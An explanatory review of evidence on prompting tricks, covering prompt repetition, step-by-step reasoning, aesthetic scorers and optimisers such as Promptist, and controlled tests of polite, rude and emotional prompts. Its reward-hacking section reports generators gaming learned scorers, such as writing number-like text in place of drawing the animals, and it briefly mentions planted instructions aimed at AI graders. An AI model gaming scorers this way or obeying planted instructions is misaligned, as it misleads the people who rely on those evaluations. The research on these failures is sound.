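*Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) explains that a chatbot writes its answer one token at a time and that each token takes a complete pass through the model's calculations. If a model has to give the product of 17 and 24 straight away, it must work out the answer in very few passes. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it makes many more passes before it answers, and the last ones only have to add two numbers it has already written. "Think step by step" therefore gives the model more calculation and somewhere to keep intermediate results.

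Kojima and colleagues introduced the phrase "Let's think step by step" in 2022, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, say it improves results substantially but makes answers longer. The models Battle and Gollapudi tested also improved far more from reasoning in steps than from any system message. Many newer models are trained to reason this way without being asked.

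A model that writes more doesn't always give better answers. Kumar and Dobariya asked four models to show their reasoning on 570 multiple-choice questions, and put one of seven openings, from flattery to threats, before each question. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote 80% more after a polite opening than after a neutral one (an average of 2,195 tokens versus 1,222), but it was no more accurate (87.7% versus 88.3%).

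Pasting a question in twice lengthens the model's input without adding to its output. These models read from left to right, so the calculation for each token can use earlier tokens but not later ones. Suppose a prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. When the model reaches the question, it can look back at the names, but it processed and stored them before it had read the question. If the user pastes the whole prompt twice, the model reads the second list after the first copy of the question, and every part of the second copy can use all of the first.

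Leviathan and colleagues tested this in early 2025 on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They told the models not to reason before answering. Repeating the prompt gave a statistically significant gain in 47 of 70 comparisons and a significant loss in none. Their threshold was lenient, but if repetition had no effect, about seven of the 70 comparisons would pass it by chance, and about half of those would be losses. The largest gains came on tasks designed to show that the method is useful. In the task with 50 names, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite improved from 21% to 97%.

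Two results support the left-to-right explanation. When Leviathan and colleagues padded the prompt with full stops to match the length of the repeated prompt, accuracy didn't improve, so added length alone doesn't explain the gain. Repetition also helped more on multiple-choice questions when the options came before the question. The explanation predicts this, because without repetition the model processes the options before it reaches the question.

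The benefit nearly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step. Of 28 comparisons, five showed a gain, one showed a loss and 22 showed no clear difference. Leviathan and colleagues had expected this, since a model that reasons often begins by restating the question, which gives it a second copy. This explanation fits the results well, but it is inferred from the models' answers. They left a closer analysis of the models' internal attention patterns to future work.

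Repeating only part of a prompt has had less consistent results. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating just the question neither helped nor hurt on three question-answering datasets. This is compatible with Leviathan and colleagues' results, because repeating the question doesn't give the model a second reading of the material before it.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2024) tested a different kind of partial repetition. The researchers asked models whether the writer of a social media post was depressed, and added a line repeating the instruction to answer only yes or no. Mistral models improved by more than 10%, most others improved by 1–2%, and Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse. The researchers suggest that Mistral models do better with repeated instructions. Another possibility is that the extra line made some models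 use the required answer format more often, so that more of their answers counted.

The left-to-right explanation might also account for why GPT-4 seemed to do better when its user accidentally pasted the email in twice, though nobody has shown that it does. It doesn't yet support repetition in image prompts such as "space whale. a whale in space", because Leviathan and colleagues tested only text. They list images as a subject for future research.

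### Phrases with no reliable effect

Any change to a prompt changes the numbers that go into the model's calculation, so even a useless phrase will alter some answers. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 49% to the right answer and 51% to a wrong one. Adding "This will be fun!" might make the right answer the more likely one. On another question, where the right answer was narrowly ahead, the same phrase might put it behind.

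If a phrase changes 12 answers out of 100 in this way, six from wrong to right and six from right to wrong, the total score stays the same and the contingency is zero. But a user who happened to try one of the six corrected questions would see a real improvement. If the chatbot always chose the most probable answer, the improvement would recur every time the user repeated the test. The phrase does help with that question, but this is very weak evidence that it will help with the next one.

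Changes that don't affect a prompt's meaning, such as capitalising a heading or replacing a colon with a dash, can also matter. Kumar and Dobariya cite a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues, in which small changes in format and wording shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on certain benchmarks. The study tested much older models, and a gap that wide was not typical. A few near-ties alone can't explain a gap of that size. Some formats may have led a model to misread the task or to answer in a form that the grading program didn't recognise.

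Sclar and colleagues also found that models' rankings on one prompt template were only weakly related to their rankings on another, so a model could look better than its rival in one format and worse in the next. A format that works well with one model is therefore a poor guide to what will work with another.

Kumar and Dobariya more recently measured the effect of changing a prompt's opening sentences rather than its format. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst of their seven openings ranged from 0.8 percentage points on ChatGPT-5-nano to 3.0 on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. These gaps are far smaller than the 76 points, although the different tests and models rule out a direct comparison. The openings also ranked differently across models. One that told the model not to waste the user's time had the highest accuracy on ChatGPT-4o and the lowest on both Gemini models.

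Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got the same score in all ten runs with each opening, so the 3-point gap between openings, about 17 of the 570 questions, was repeatable on those questions. Testing whether the gap holds more generally would require new questions rather than more runs.

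## How learned scorers reward popular phrases and learn from them

Pavlichenko and Ustalov tested modifiers with human judges, but a test can also use a learned scorer. If the scorer gives higher marks when the prompt includes "artstation", that is some evidence that the phrase helps. The strength of that evidence depends on whose ratings the scorer learned from and what those people were rating.

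### How an aesthetic predictor works

LAION, the nonprofit that compiled Stable Diffusion's training pictures, also built the aesthetic predictor used in much of the research on image prompts. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes it as a small model that predicts how much people would like a picture, on a scale from 1 to 10.

The predictor relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with their captions. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers and a piece of text into another list of the same length, and the two lists are similar when the text suits the picture. The predictor uses only the picture's list. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

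score = *b* + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

The *f*s are the numbers CLIP computes from the picture. Training adjusts *b* and the weights to bring the scores as close as possible to people's ratings, and leaves CLIP unchanged.

If one of CLIP's numbers were high for glossy lighting and raters tended to like glossy pictures, training would give that number a positive weight. (The real numbers seldom have such a neat meaning.) The same amount of gloss would then add the same number of points to a picture of a dragon as to one of a teapot. The sum can't add points for gloss in a fantasy painting and subtract them for gloss in a snapshot, unless one of CLIP's numbers already combines gloss with the type of picture.

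The ratings for the second version came from three collections: 176,000 ratings of AI-generated pictures, 15,000 rated logos, and about 250,000 photographs from the website dpchallenge.com. Prompt folklore may have had some influence on this data, because the AI-generated pictures came from prompts that users had submitted.

The developers' own taste also influenced the choice of model. Some more complicated models predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but LAION kept the simple sum because its ranking of pictures looked best "in our subjective view".

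LAION then scored the 2.37 billion pictures in LAION-5B that had English captions. About 600 million, or a quarter, scored 5 or higher, and Stable Diffusion's developers used those to train its first version.

The scores didn't depend on captions, but the filter could still change what the generator learned about a word. If half of the pictures with "artstation" in their captions passed, compared with a quarter of all pictures, the word would be twice as common in the filtered collection as in the original. But the filter would also remove the worst pictures, both with and without the word, so the word would indicate a smaller difference in quality. Schuhmann doesn't compare the captions before and after filtering, so we don't know which effect was larger.

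### What Promptist learned from users

Promptist, a prompt optimiser from Microsoft, rewrites a plain request so that the resulting pictures score higher. Hao, Chi and colleagues built it for early versions of Stable Diffusion from GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, and described it in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022). Promptist is now mainly of historical interest, but the paper gives its reward formula, so readers can work out how much reward popular phrases earned.

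The first stage of training was imitation. Hao and colleagues collected 90,000 prompts from Lexica and made four plainer versions of each, for example by cutting off the modifiers or having a language model rephrase the request. One Lexica prompt was "dieselpunk blue wolf with fuzzy tail, concept art, dramatic, fantasy, pixiv", and its plainest version stopped after "tail". GPT-2 learned from the resulting 360,000 pairs to turn the plain version back into the full one. This taught it which phrases Lexica's users added, but not whether those phrases helped.

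The second stage was reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. Promptist wrote a longer prompt for each plain request, and Stable Diffusion made three pictures from it. Two automatic measures rated the pictures, and training adjusted Promptist to favour wording that earned a higher reward. Very long prompts sometimes produced attractive but misleading pictures, so Hao and colleagues varied the maximum length at random to stop Promptist from trying only long prompts.

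The reward for a new prompt was:

reward = aesthetic gain + min(20 × relevance − 5.6, 0) − drift penalty

The aesthetic gain is the LAION predictor's score for pictures from the new prompt minus its score for pictures from the original. Relevance is CLIP's measure of how well the new pictures match the original request. The "min" takes the smaller of the calculated result and zero. A relevance of 0.28 or more therefore neither adds nor subtracts points, and each 0.01 below 0.28 subtracts 0.2 points.

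The drift penalty grows as Promptist's wording moves away from what it would have written at the end of the imitation stage. Hao and colleagues added it to stop the program from over-optimising the scores. It also kept Promptist close to the vocabulary of Lexica's users, because the search began with their phrases and was penalised for moving away from them. So when Promptist recommends "artstation", it hasn't discovered the phrase independently.

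Its rewrites look much like what users were already typing. It added "intricate, elegant, highly detailed, digital painting, artstation, concept art" and several more modifiers to "The roof is wet from the rain". It added Greg Rutkowski's name to a prompt about a rabbit in a space suit. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that Lexica's prompts tend to produce artwork rather than realistic photographs, because most of them name at least one artist.

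### What the modifiers earned

Hao and colleagues compared the plain, human-engineered and optimised versions of prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts people typed on Stable Diffusion's Discord server. The first two columns of numbers in the table are their averages. The other three come from applying the reward formula, without its drift penalty, to those averages.

| Prompt | Aesthetic score | Relevance | Aesthetic gain | Relevance term | Sum |
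|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.47 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-engineered | 5.87 | 0.26 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Promptist, imitation only | 6.15 | 0.25 | 0.68 | −0.60 | 0.08 |
| Promptist, fully trained | 6.26 | 0.26 | 0.79 | −0.40 | 0.39 |

On these figures, the modifiers that people added raised aesthetics scores by about 0.40 and lowered relevance scores by about 0.40, for no net gain over plain prompts. Promptist lowered relevance by about the same amount but raised aesthetics almost twice as much.

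This sum is approximate. A relevance of 0.26 could be anything from 0.255 to 0.265 before rounding, which puts the loss between 0.3 and 0.5. The formula also applies to each picture separately, so using the average relevance can understate the loss. If one picture has a relevance of 0.24 and another 0.32, their average of 0.28 implies no loss. But the first picture loses 0.8 and the second gains nothing for its higher relevance, so the average loss is 0.4.

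When Hao and colleagues measured rewards on Stable Diffusion 1.5, plain prompts from DiffusionDB averaged −0.32, human-engineered prompts −0.18 and Promptist's prompts 0.06. The plain prompts lost all their points on relevance, because the rest of the reward measures improvement over the plain prompt itself. By this measure the human modifiers helped, but they raised the average by only 0.14, compared with 0.38 for Promptist.

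Relevance may have dropped even if the pictures still showed what the user asked for. *PromptSculptor* (2025), which describes a newer prompt optimiser, points out that a plain prompt has a built-in advantage on this measure, because CLIP compares the picture with the same words that produced it. Showing a wet roof as a digital painting could lower the match even if the roof was still wet. Hao and colleagues considered a relevance of about 0.26 good enough, although their formula deducts points below 0.28.

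They also tried adding stock phrases to every prompt, using six random combinations of the 15 most common modifiers. Ordinary photo captions had an average reward of −0.38 with nothing added. Adding "8 k, trending on artstation, concept art" raised it to −0.29, and the best combination, "digital painting, intricate, fantasy", raised it to −0.20, but "highly detailed, elegant, smooth" lowered it to −0.41. Popular phrases therefore often raised the reward, but by less than their popularity might suggest. The best combination for the captions did poorly on prompts from DiffusionDB.

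### Whether people agreed with the scores

Because a higher score doesn't guarantee a better picture, Hao and colleagues also asked three people to rank the results. They generally preferred pictures from Promptist's prompts to those from the plain prompts. Promptist's advantage over human-engineered prompts was smaller. Hao and colleagues concluded that the aesthetic score measures quality "to some extent", and suggested including direct human feedback in the reward.

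The rise from 5.47 to 6.26 therefore reflected a difference that people could see. But the raters judged which pictures were more attractive, and someone may find a painting of a roof more attractive than a photograph of it without thinking the user wanted a painting.

Other optimisers have raised the scores by similar amounts. *NeuroPrompts* (2023) reports an average aesthetic score of 6.27 for its optimised prompts, 0.63 higher than for plain prompts and 0.35 higher than for prompts written by people. It suggests that its program learned from a large collection of human prompts how popular keywords relate to aesthetics.

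Human judges don't always prefer pictures made from longer prompts. In the human evaluation for *PromptSculptor*, plain prompts had a preference score of 69.85%, while prompts extended by an older program called MagicPrompt had 67.28%. The gap is small and could be chance, but it is no evidence that MagicPrompt's additions made the pictures more appealing. Prompts expanded by GPT-4 scored 75.32% and PromptSculptor's own scored 80.12%, so whether extra words helped seems to have depended on which words they were.

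Some newer optimisers focus more on content. *VisualPrompter* (2025) describes a program that checks a generated picture for things the user asked for but didn't get, then revises the prompt to emphasise them. If the user asks for a dragon and a teapot and the picture has no teapot, the program can revise the prompt to emphasise the teapot rather than add "artstation".

### How users' choices became a scorer

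Users also influence scorers. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, built the first Human Preference Score, a preference model, from the chat history of the Stable Diffusion Discord server. Users there typed a prompt, received several pictures (usually four), and sent one back to the bot for refinement. Wu and colleagues treated that picture as the user's favourite. This gave them 25,205 choices by 2,659 users, covering 98,807 pictures in total.

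They then retrained part of CLIP on most of these choices. For each prompt, training moved CLIP's numbers for the text closer to those for the chosen picture and further from those for the rejected ones. The resulting score measures how well a picture suits a prompt, as judged by people who used that server.

On 5,000 choices set aside for testing, random guessing would have picked the user's favourite 26.1% of the time. LAION's aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, picked it 31.4% of the time. The new scorer, which had learned from thousands of other choices, reached 43.5%, about the same as people who tried to guess the users' choices (42.0%). Wu and colleagues attribute people's low accuracy to how much tastes vary.

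The words in users' prompts determined which kinds of picture they chose between. If many users asked for polished fantasy art, the scorer would be trained on many choices between polished fantasy pictures and fewer between, say, ordinary photographs. These choices couldn't directly teach the scorer that "artstation" improves a picture, because all the pictures in a set came from the same prompt.

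Wu and colleagues warn that experienced users wrote many of the prompts, probably adjusting them to get the most out of Stable Diffusion, and that the language differs from how people normally write. They also note that the server's active users represent only a small part of the world's taste.

Wu and colleagues then changed Stable Diffusion itself. They used the scorer to sort pictures in DiffusionDB into good and bad examples, and trained the generator further on 37,572 good ones and 21,108 bad ones, together with ordinary pictures from LAION. They captioned each generated picture with the prompt that had produced it, adding "Weird image." to the start if the picture was bad. When making new pictures, they steered the generator away from that phrase. "Weird image." is a planted tag like "worst quality", except that users' choices on Discord indirectly determined which pictures got it.

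Five people compared a picture from the adapted generator with one from the original for each of 100 prompts from DiffusionDB. A majority chose the adapted generator's picture for 72 of the prompts. The pictures improved most where the original had obvious faults, such as unnatural limbs.

In this case, users' prompts and choices changed a later scorer, which in turn changed a generator. Prompts that people had typed on Discord, including their modifiers, became training captions. Co-evolution also requires that the change affect which phrases succeed. Wu and colleagues compared the two generators on the same prompts but didn't test whether "artstation" or any other modifier helped more or less after the extra training.

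### Taking the style words out

For version 2 of the Human Preference Score, also from 2023, the developers counted style words in DiffusionDB. "Greg Rutkowski" appeared in about 15% of prompts and "artstation" in 28.5%. *What is in a Text-to-Image Prompt* found "artstation" in an even larger share of the prompts it examined. A scorer trained on prompts like these would see a few fashionable styles far more often than most others.

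The developers concluded that this bias would cause problems for training and testing, so they had ChatGPT remove the style words and rewrite each prompt as a clear sentence. In their experiments, version 2 generalised better than version 1 and two other preference models.

Popular phrases influenced this scorer partly because they were popular enough that its developers removed them. Removing them reduced one way for prompt folklore to reach later models. The taste behind the phrases remained, because people who like glossy fantasy art can still choose the glossiest picture when the prompt doesn't include "artstation".

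### Why optimised prompts can end up alike

Optimisers can also narrow the range of phrases in use. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, observed that Promptist tends to add similar endings to different requests. They warn that such a method may do little more than follow a simple rule for what to add. Promptist earned higher rewards than the six stock combinations that Hao and colleagues tried, but those were random mixtures. A single fixed ending chosen by a careful search might have come closer to Promptist's rewards.

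Training for the highest average score tends to reduce variety, even when the scorer has no flaws. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) proves this for image generators. Suppose that for some prompt, one picture scores 7.00 and every other possible picture scores 6.99 or less. A generator that sometimes produces other pictures averages less than 7.00, so it gets the highest average only by producing the first picture every time. The proof assumes that training can change the generator without restriction, but Jena and colleagues also saw a severe loss of variety with a more limited form of training. In one example, pictures of an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn scored highly but had lost the original generator's variety of poses and backgrounds.

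The same argument applies to prompts, where it implies that an optimiser will always give the same request the same ending. It doesn't explain why requests for a rabbit and a roof get similar endings. This is probably because the aesthetic predictor scores only the picture, not how well it matches the request, so wording that raises the score of a rabbit picture will often raise the score of a roof picture too.

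Yun and colleagues' alternative is to choose prompts with a probability that depends on their reward. The probability of a prompt is proportional to

(its probability before optimisation) × e^(reward / *β*)

where *β* controls how strongly the program favours high rewards. Suppose that two endings were equally likely at first, that their rewards are 0.4 and 0.3, and that *β* is 0.1. A program that looks only for the highest reward always uses the first. Under this formula it uses the first about 73% of the time and the second about 27%.

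Adding a drift penalty to the reward should, in theory, lead to this same mixture, but Promptist had such a penalty and still settled on similar endings, as did Yun and colleagues' first attempt. As training went on, more of the network's units became inactive and the prompts became more alike. They addressed this by periodically resetting part of the network while retraining it on prompts that had already earned high rewards. They reported that the prompts were then more varied and the pictures still good. The reward was the same as Promptist's, however, so the program was choosing from a wider range of phrases that the same scorers rated highly.

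An image generator settles the general arrangement of a picture in the early steps of removing noise and adds detail in later steps. Jena and colleagues therefore rely more on the original generator at the start and more on the optimised one towards the end. In a user study, this gave more varied and better pictures than the optimised generator alone.

### Exploiting a flaw or satisfying a taste

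Researchers use the term "reward hacking" when a model earns high scores in a way that defeats the purpose of the scoring. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, define it as improving on an imperfect measure while getting worse at the real goal. Jena and colleagues also use it for a loss of variety, which can happen even if each picture is scored correctly. A change in style that raises the score might not be reward hacking if people actually prefer it.

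Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) provide a case of each in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. In one experiment, they trained Stable Diffusion to raise its score from LAION's aesthetic predictor on prompts naming common animals. For the prompt "wolf", the average score rose from 5.95 to 6.63. The generator's output changed from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings. Black and colleagues note that the highest-rated pictures in the predictor's training data were mostly artwork, so the generator was producing the kind of picture those raters had liked. Someone who wanted a photograph of a wolf would still be annoyed, but the fault would lie in applying one group's taste to another person's request.

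In another experiment, the researchers asked an image generator for a certain number of animals and based the reward on how LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, interpreted the result. The generator learned to write something resembling the number instead of drawing the right number of animals. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". Nobody had expressed a preference for such pictures, so the flaw was clearly in the scorer. AI models that grade text can have a similar weakness. Researchers at Wharton found that most frontier models resisted instructions planted in the text, but an older small model did not.

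When adding "artstation" to a prompt raises a picture's score, the word might have brought out a style that people like or a feature that the scorer overrates. We can't tell which from the score alone, so somebody has to look at the pictures.

Training a model to please a learned scorer can turn a real human preference into a flaw. When Hong and colleagues trained the image generator Janus-Pro to earn high marks from the Human Preference Score, its pictures became vivid and then unrealistically saturated. This may be because people had preferred the more colourful of two ordinary pictures, and the scorer kept adding points for colour well beyond the range those people had seen.

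The pictures also developed faults that are unlikely to reflect anyone's taste, such as duplicated limbs, impossible tennis rackets, and a human body merged with a bear's head. Similar faults appeared when Hong and colleagues used other scorers, including ones that check whether the picture contains the right objects. Combining the preference score with one of these checks helped only partly.

To test whether scorers detect such faults, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with one sound picture and one with visible distortions. Random guessing would pick the sound picture in about 101 pairs. The Human Preference Score rated it higher in 108, hardly better than chance, and LAION's aesthetic predictor did so in only 84. ImageReward, the best of the existing scorers, got 133 pairs right, and a scorer that Hong and colleagues developed specifically to detect distortions,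 using about 200 example pictures, got 161.

These pairs test for one kind of fault, and a scorer that fails on them may still be useful for comparing the style of two pictures without such faults. But they show that a phrase could raise an aesthetic score while making objects less believable, and a user who judged by the score alone wouldn't notice.

Some of the improvement from the preference score was real. On a separate benchmark, training with the score raised Janus-Pro's aesthetics rating from 0.379 to 0.612 and its realism rating from 0.355 to 0.452. When Hong and colleagues added their distortion scorer to the training, realism rose further, to 0.576, but aesthetics fell to 0.547, apparently because some of the earlier gain had depended on pictures that weren't quite believable.

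## What controlled tests of chatbot tricks have found

Multiple-choice questions have right answers, so researchers can test a chatbot trick by counting correct answers instead of relying on a learned scorer. They ask the same questions with and without the trick phrase and compare the scores. The difference is the phrase's effect on those questions, which may not be the same on others. Much of the confusion about rude prompts comes from assuming that an effect measured on one set of questions applies to others.

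### The evidence for rudeness

In October 2025, Dobariya and Kumar reported that GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, answered more accurately when they insulted it. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to write 50 four-option questions, with answers, on subjects such as maths, science and history. The very polite versions began with lines like "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and the very rude ones with lines like "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Neutral versions had no opening. GPT-4o had to reply with only a letter.

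Over ten runs, accuracy rose as the prompts became ruder, from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 81.4% for polite, 82.2% for neutral, 82.8% for rude and 84.8% for very rude. The difference between very polite and very rude prompts was four percentage points, or two of the 50 questions.

Dobariya and Kumar used a paired t-test to check whether chance could explain the gaps between tones. For each pair of tones, the test compares the average gap with how much the gap varied from run to run. It gives a p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least that large if tone made no difference. Eight of the ten pairs had a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold. The p-value was 0.0024 for very polite against neutral, and for very polite against very rude it was so small that they printed it as zero.

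### What repeated runs can't measure

Those p-values only indicate whether GPT-4o would show the same gap on a repeat of the same 50 questions. Someone deciding whether to insult a chatbot needs to know if the gap would also appear on other questions.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the insults change the answers to two questions from always wrong to always right and don't affect the other 48. Every run then shows a gap of exactly four points, so a test based on runs would make the result look certain. But only two questions changed, and if insults were just as likely to spoil an answer as to correct one, both changes would go in the same direction half the time.

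Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general rule. When researchers compare two prompts on the same questions, the uncertainty in the gap, measured as a variance, is

(*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

where *n* is the number of questions and *K* is the number of times the model answers each one. *W* stands for the randomness in repeated answers to the same question, and *V* for how much the phrase's effect differs between questions. More runs shrink *W*/*K* towards zero but do nothing to *V*. Only more questions reduce that part.

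*V* can be large. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 198 PhD-level science questions 100 times each, starting with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". The choice of opening changed the success rate by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These gaps are far too big to be chance, but they nearly cancelled out over the full set, and the researchers found no significant overall difference. Someone who tried only a few of the questions could have become convinced that either opening was the better one.

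Repeated answers to the same question also tend to agree. *RCCM* (2026), a study of reasoning prompts, collected 960 more answers to 60 questions it had already used. About 92% had the same result, right or wrong, as the first time. The paper warns that "repeated responses are not additional independent questions". Counting them as independent makes a result look more precise than it is, according to Chandrahas (2026) in *evalci*.

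### The same questions again, and more of them

Dobariya and Kumar's later work shows that the small p-values guaranteed little. In February 2026 they ran the 50 questions on GPT-4o again. The table shows both sets of results, along with two tests on 570 questions from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions in 57 subjects. All figures are GPT-4o's average percentage accuracy over ten runs.

| Tone | 50 questions, 2025 | 50 questions, February 2026 | 570 questions, letter only | 570 questions, with reasoning |
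|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | – | – | 80.8 | 88.6 |
| Very polite | 80.8 | 82.2 | 81.0 | 88.5 |
| Polite | 81.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 88.7 |
| Neutral | 82.2 | 80.4 | 81.3 | 87.8 |
| Rude | 82.8 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 89.0 |
| Very rude | 84.8 | 82.6 | 81.2 | 88.2 |
| Threatening | – | – | 79.3 | 88.7 |

In the second column, scores no longer rise steadily from polite to rude. Very rude prompts still come first, but only 0.4 points, or a fifth of a question, ahead of very polite ones. In 2025 very polite prompts did significantly worse than neutral ones. In the 2026 test, which Dobariya and Kumar reported that May, they did significantly better (p = 0.023). The two results can't both reflect a stable effect of politeness. OpenAI may have changed the model between the tests, or the settings may have differed, but either way the first result was a poor guide to the second.

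New questions had a similar effect on the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model. On the set of 50 questions, it scored 92% with very rude prompts and 84% with neutral ones, a larger advantage for rudeness than GPT-4o ever showed. On the set of 570, it scored 67.0% with very rude prompts and 70.9% with neutral ones.

Cai, Shen and colleagues (*Does Tone Change the Answer?*, 2025) had already taken very polite and very rude openings from the first study and tested them with 1,446 questions on three other models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout). They kept the instruction to give only a letter. They also ran each question ten times, but averaged each question's runs before measuring how much the effect varied between questions, so their margins of error do apply to new questions of the same kind.

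Cai and colleagues made 36 comparisons between very rude prompts and neutral or polite ones. The neutral or polite version did better in 27 and the very rude version in five, but most differences were too small to separate from chance. The clearest were in philosophy, where GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout each scored about three points lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones. Adding the comparisons between polite and neutral prompts brings the total to 54 comparisons by subject, of which four showed significant differences. Chance alone would produce two or three. The results give only weak support to the idea that rudeness hurts performance, and none to the idea that it helps.

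### With room to reason

The last column of the table comes from Kumar and Dobariya's July 2026 study. GPT-4o scored 88.47% when they addressed it very politely and 88.16% when they addressed it very rudely. This reversed the earlier gap, but the difference was fewer than two questions out of 570.

The July test kept the model's name but changed almost everything else, so it wasn't an exact replication. The questions came from MMLU, and the model now had to reason before choosing a letter. The openings were also new. "Are you completely stupid?" replaced "You poor creature", and the very polite prompt now began with a hope that the model's day was going well. Neutral prompts, which had no opening in 2025, now had a 20-word one, so that all seven were about the same length. Because of these changes, the July result can't prove that the 2025 result was a fluke, but it does show that the advantage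 of rudeness, if it was ever real, didn't persist after ordinary changes to the wording and task.

Threats are a useful test of this because Sergey Brin said that all models tend to do better with them. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost with a threat instead of a neutral prompt in the two studies that used 570 questions.

| Model | Letter only (May 2026) | With reasoning (July 2026) |
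|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | +0.9 |
| ChatGPT-5-nano | −11.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.3 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −6.7 | −1.2 |

The effect of a threat reversed between the two studies for three of the four models. Neither study found that all four did better with a threat, so Brin's rule does not hold as he stated it, although a threat might still help some model on some task.

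Tone did matter in the May study, where flattery cut Flash Lite's accuracy from 70.9% to 60.5%. The model gave practically identical answers in every run, so Dobariya and Kumar couldn't use variation between runs and compared the tones question by question. The drop was far too large to be chance by that stricter method. They suggest tone may switch a model between different ways of reasoning, but they call this speculative. In July, when the model could reason first, flattery lowered its accuracy by only 1.4 points.

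The same kind of count helps assess Flash Lite's three-point gap between neutral and rude prompts in the July study. Kumar and Dobariya found 25 questions that the model got right with the neutral opening and wrong with the rude one. Since the neutral score was 17 questions higher, eight must have gone the other way. If the opening made no difference, a split as uneven as 25 to 8 would occur about once in 200 tries. But seven openings make 21 possible pairs, and this pair had the largest gap in total score. Allowing for that raises the chance to as much as one in ten, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

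### Longer and shorter answers

Kumar and Dobariya found much larger effects on answer length. For each model, they compared the openings that produced the longest and shortest answers on average. The shortest were 13% shorter than the longest on ChatGPT-5-nano, 23% shorter on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 44.3% shorter on Flash Lite. (The Flash Lite figure is the 80% gap between polite and neutral prompts given earlier, measured from the longer answer.) Companies building products on these models usually pay by the token, so an opening that barely affects accuracy could still noticeably affect the bill.

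Tone may not be the cause, though. The rude opening told the model not to "give any extra text", the very rude one asked for an answer "without any useless commentary", and the neutral one asked for "the single letter". On GPT-4o, the rude opening produced the shortest answers, averaging 223 tokens, while flattery, which didn't ask for brevity, produced the longest, averaging 291. A request for brevity would probably shorten answers even if it were polite.

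That can't be the whole explanation, because Flash Lite wrote 35% more after the rude opening than after the neutral one, even though both openings asked for less text. To separate the two causes, researchers could test a polite request for brevity and an insult that doesn't mention length.

### Emotional prompts

People also tell chatbots how they feel. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks. The benchmarks covered maths, medicine, reading, common sense, social situations and mixed hard reasoning tasks. One of the sad sentences was "I feel like crying over this mess."

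The full figures for grade-school maths cover four models and six emotions, or 24 combinations. In 21 of them, the score changed by less than one percentage point. The other three scores all fell, and the largest drop was from 94.7% to 92.9%, when an angry sentence came before questions to the open model GPT-OSS. The largest gain was under half a point. It made little difference whether the sentence came before, inside or after the question.

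Rewriting the question itself lowered scores much more. All 24 scores fell, by 1.3 to 7.8 points, perhaps because some of the rewritten questions had lost or blurred a detail. Rephrasing a request to sound more desperate could therefore make the answer worse, even if the desperate tone helps a little.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether stronger emotions or human-written sentences would change the results. On medical questions, they tried "I am afraid", "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid", with similar scales for the other emotions. Accuracy stayed close to the score without any emotion. Because sentences written by an AI model might not sound like real feelings, they also had four graduate students write their own for a sample of medical questions. The results were about the same.

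Results varied more on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. Zhao and colleagues then trained a small program to pick an emotion for each question, and it did better than the average result from using one emotion for every question. They take this as a sign that emotion carries some usable information. But picking the best of several openings might help whatever the openings are about, and their comparison doesn't rule that out because the program never had neutral sentences to pick from.

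*How Human Is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) tested a task closer to office work and got a different result. The researchers recruited 200 US workers with supervisory duties. Each asked GPT-4o for a public statement from a toy company whose product had made children ill, then asked it twice to improve the draft. The researchers randomly assigned participants to praise the model, get angry with it, blame it or stay neutral when asking for improvements. Four raters scored the improvement from 1 (none) to 5 (substantial).

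Raters' scores averaged 3.70 for praise, 3.53 for anger, 3.32 for blame and 2.84 for neutral requests. Praise and anger scored significantly higher than neutral requests, but blame did not. Answers weren't significantly longer in any group, so length alone doesn't explain the higher scores.

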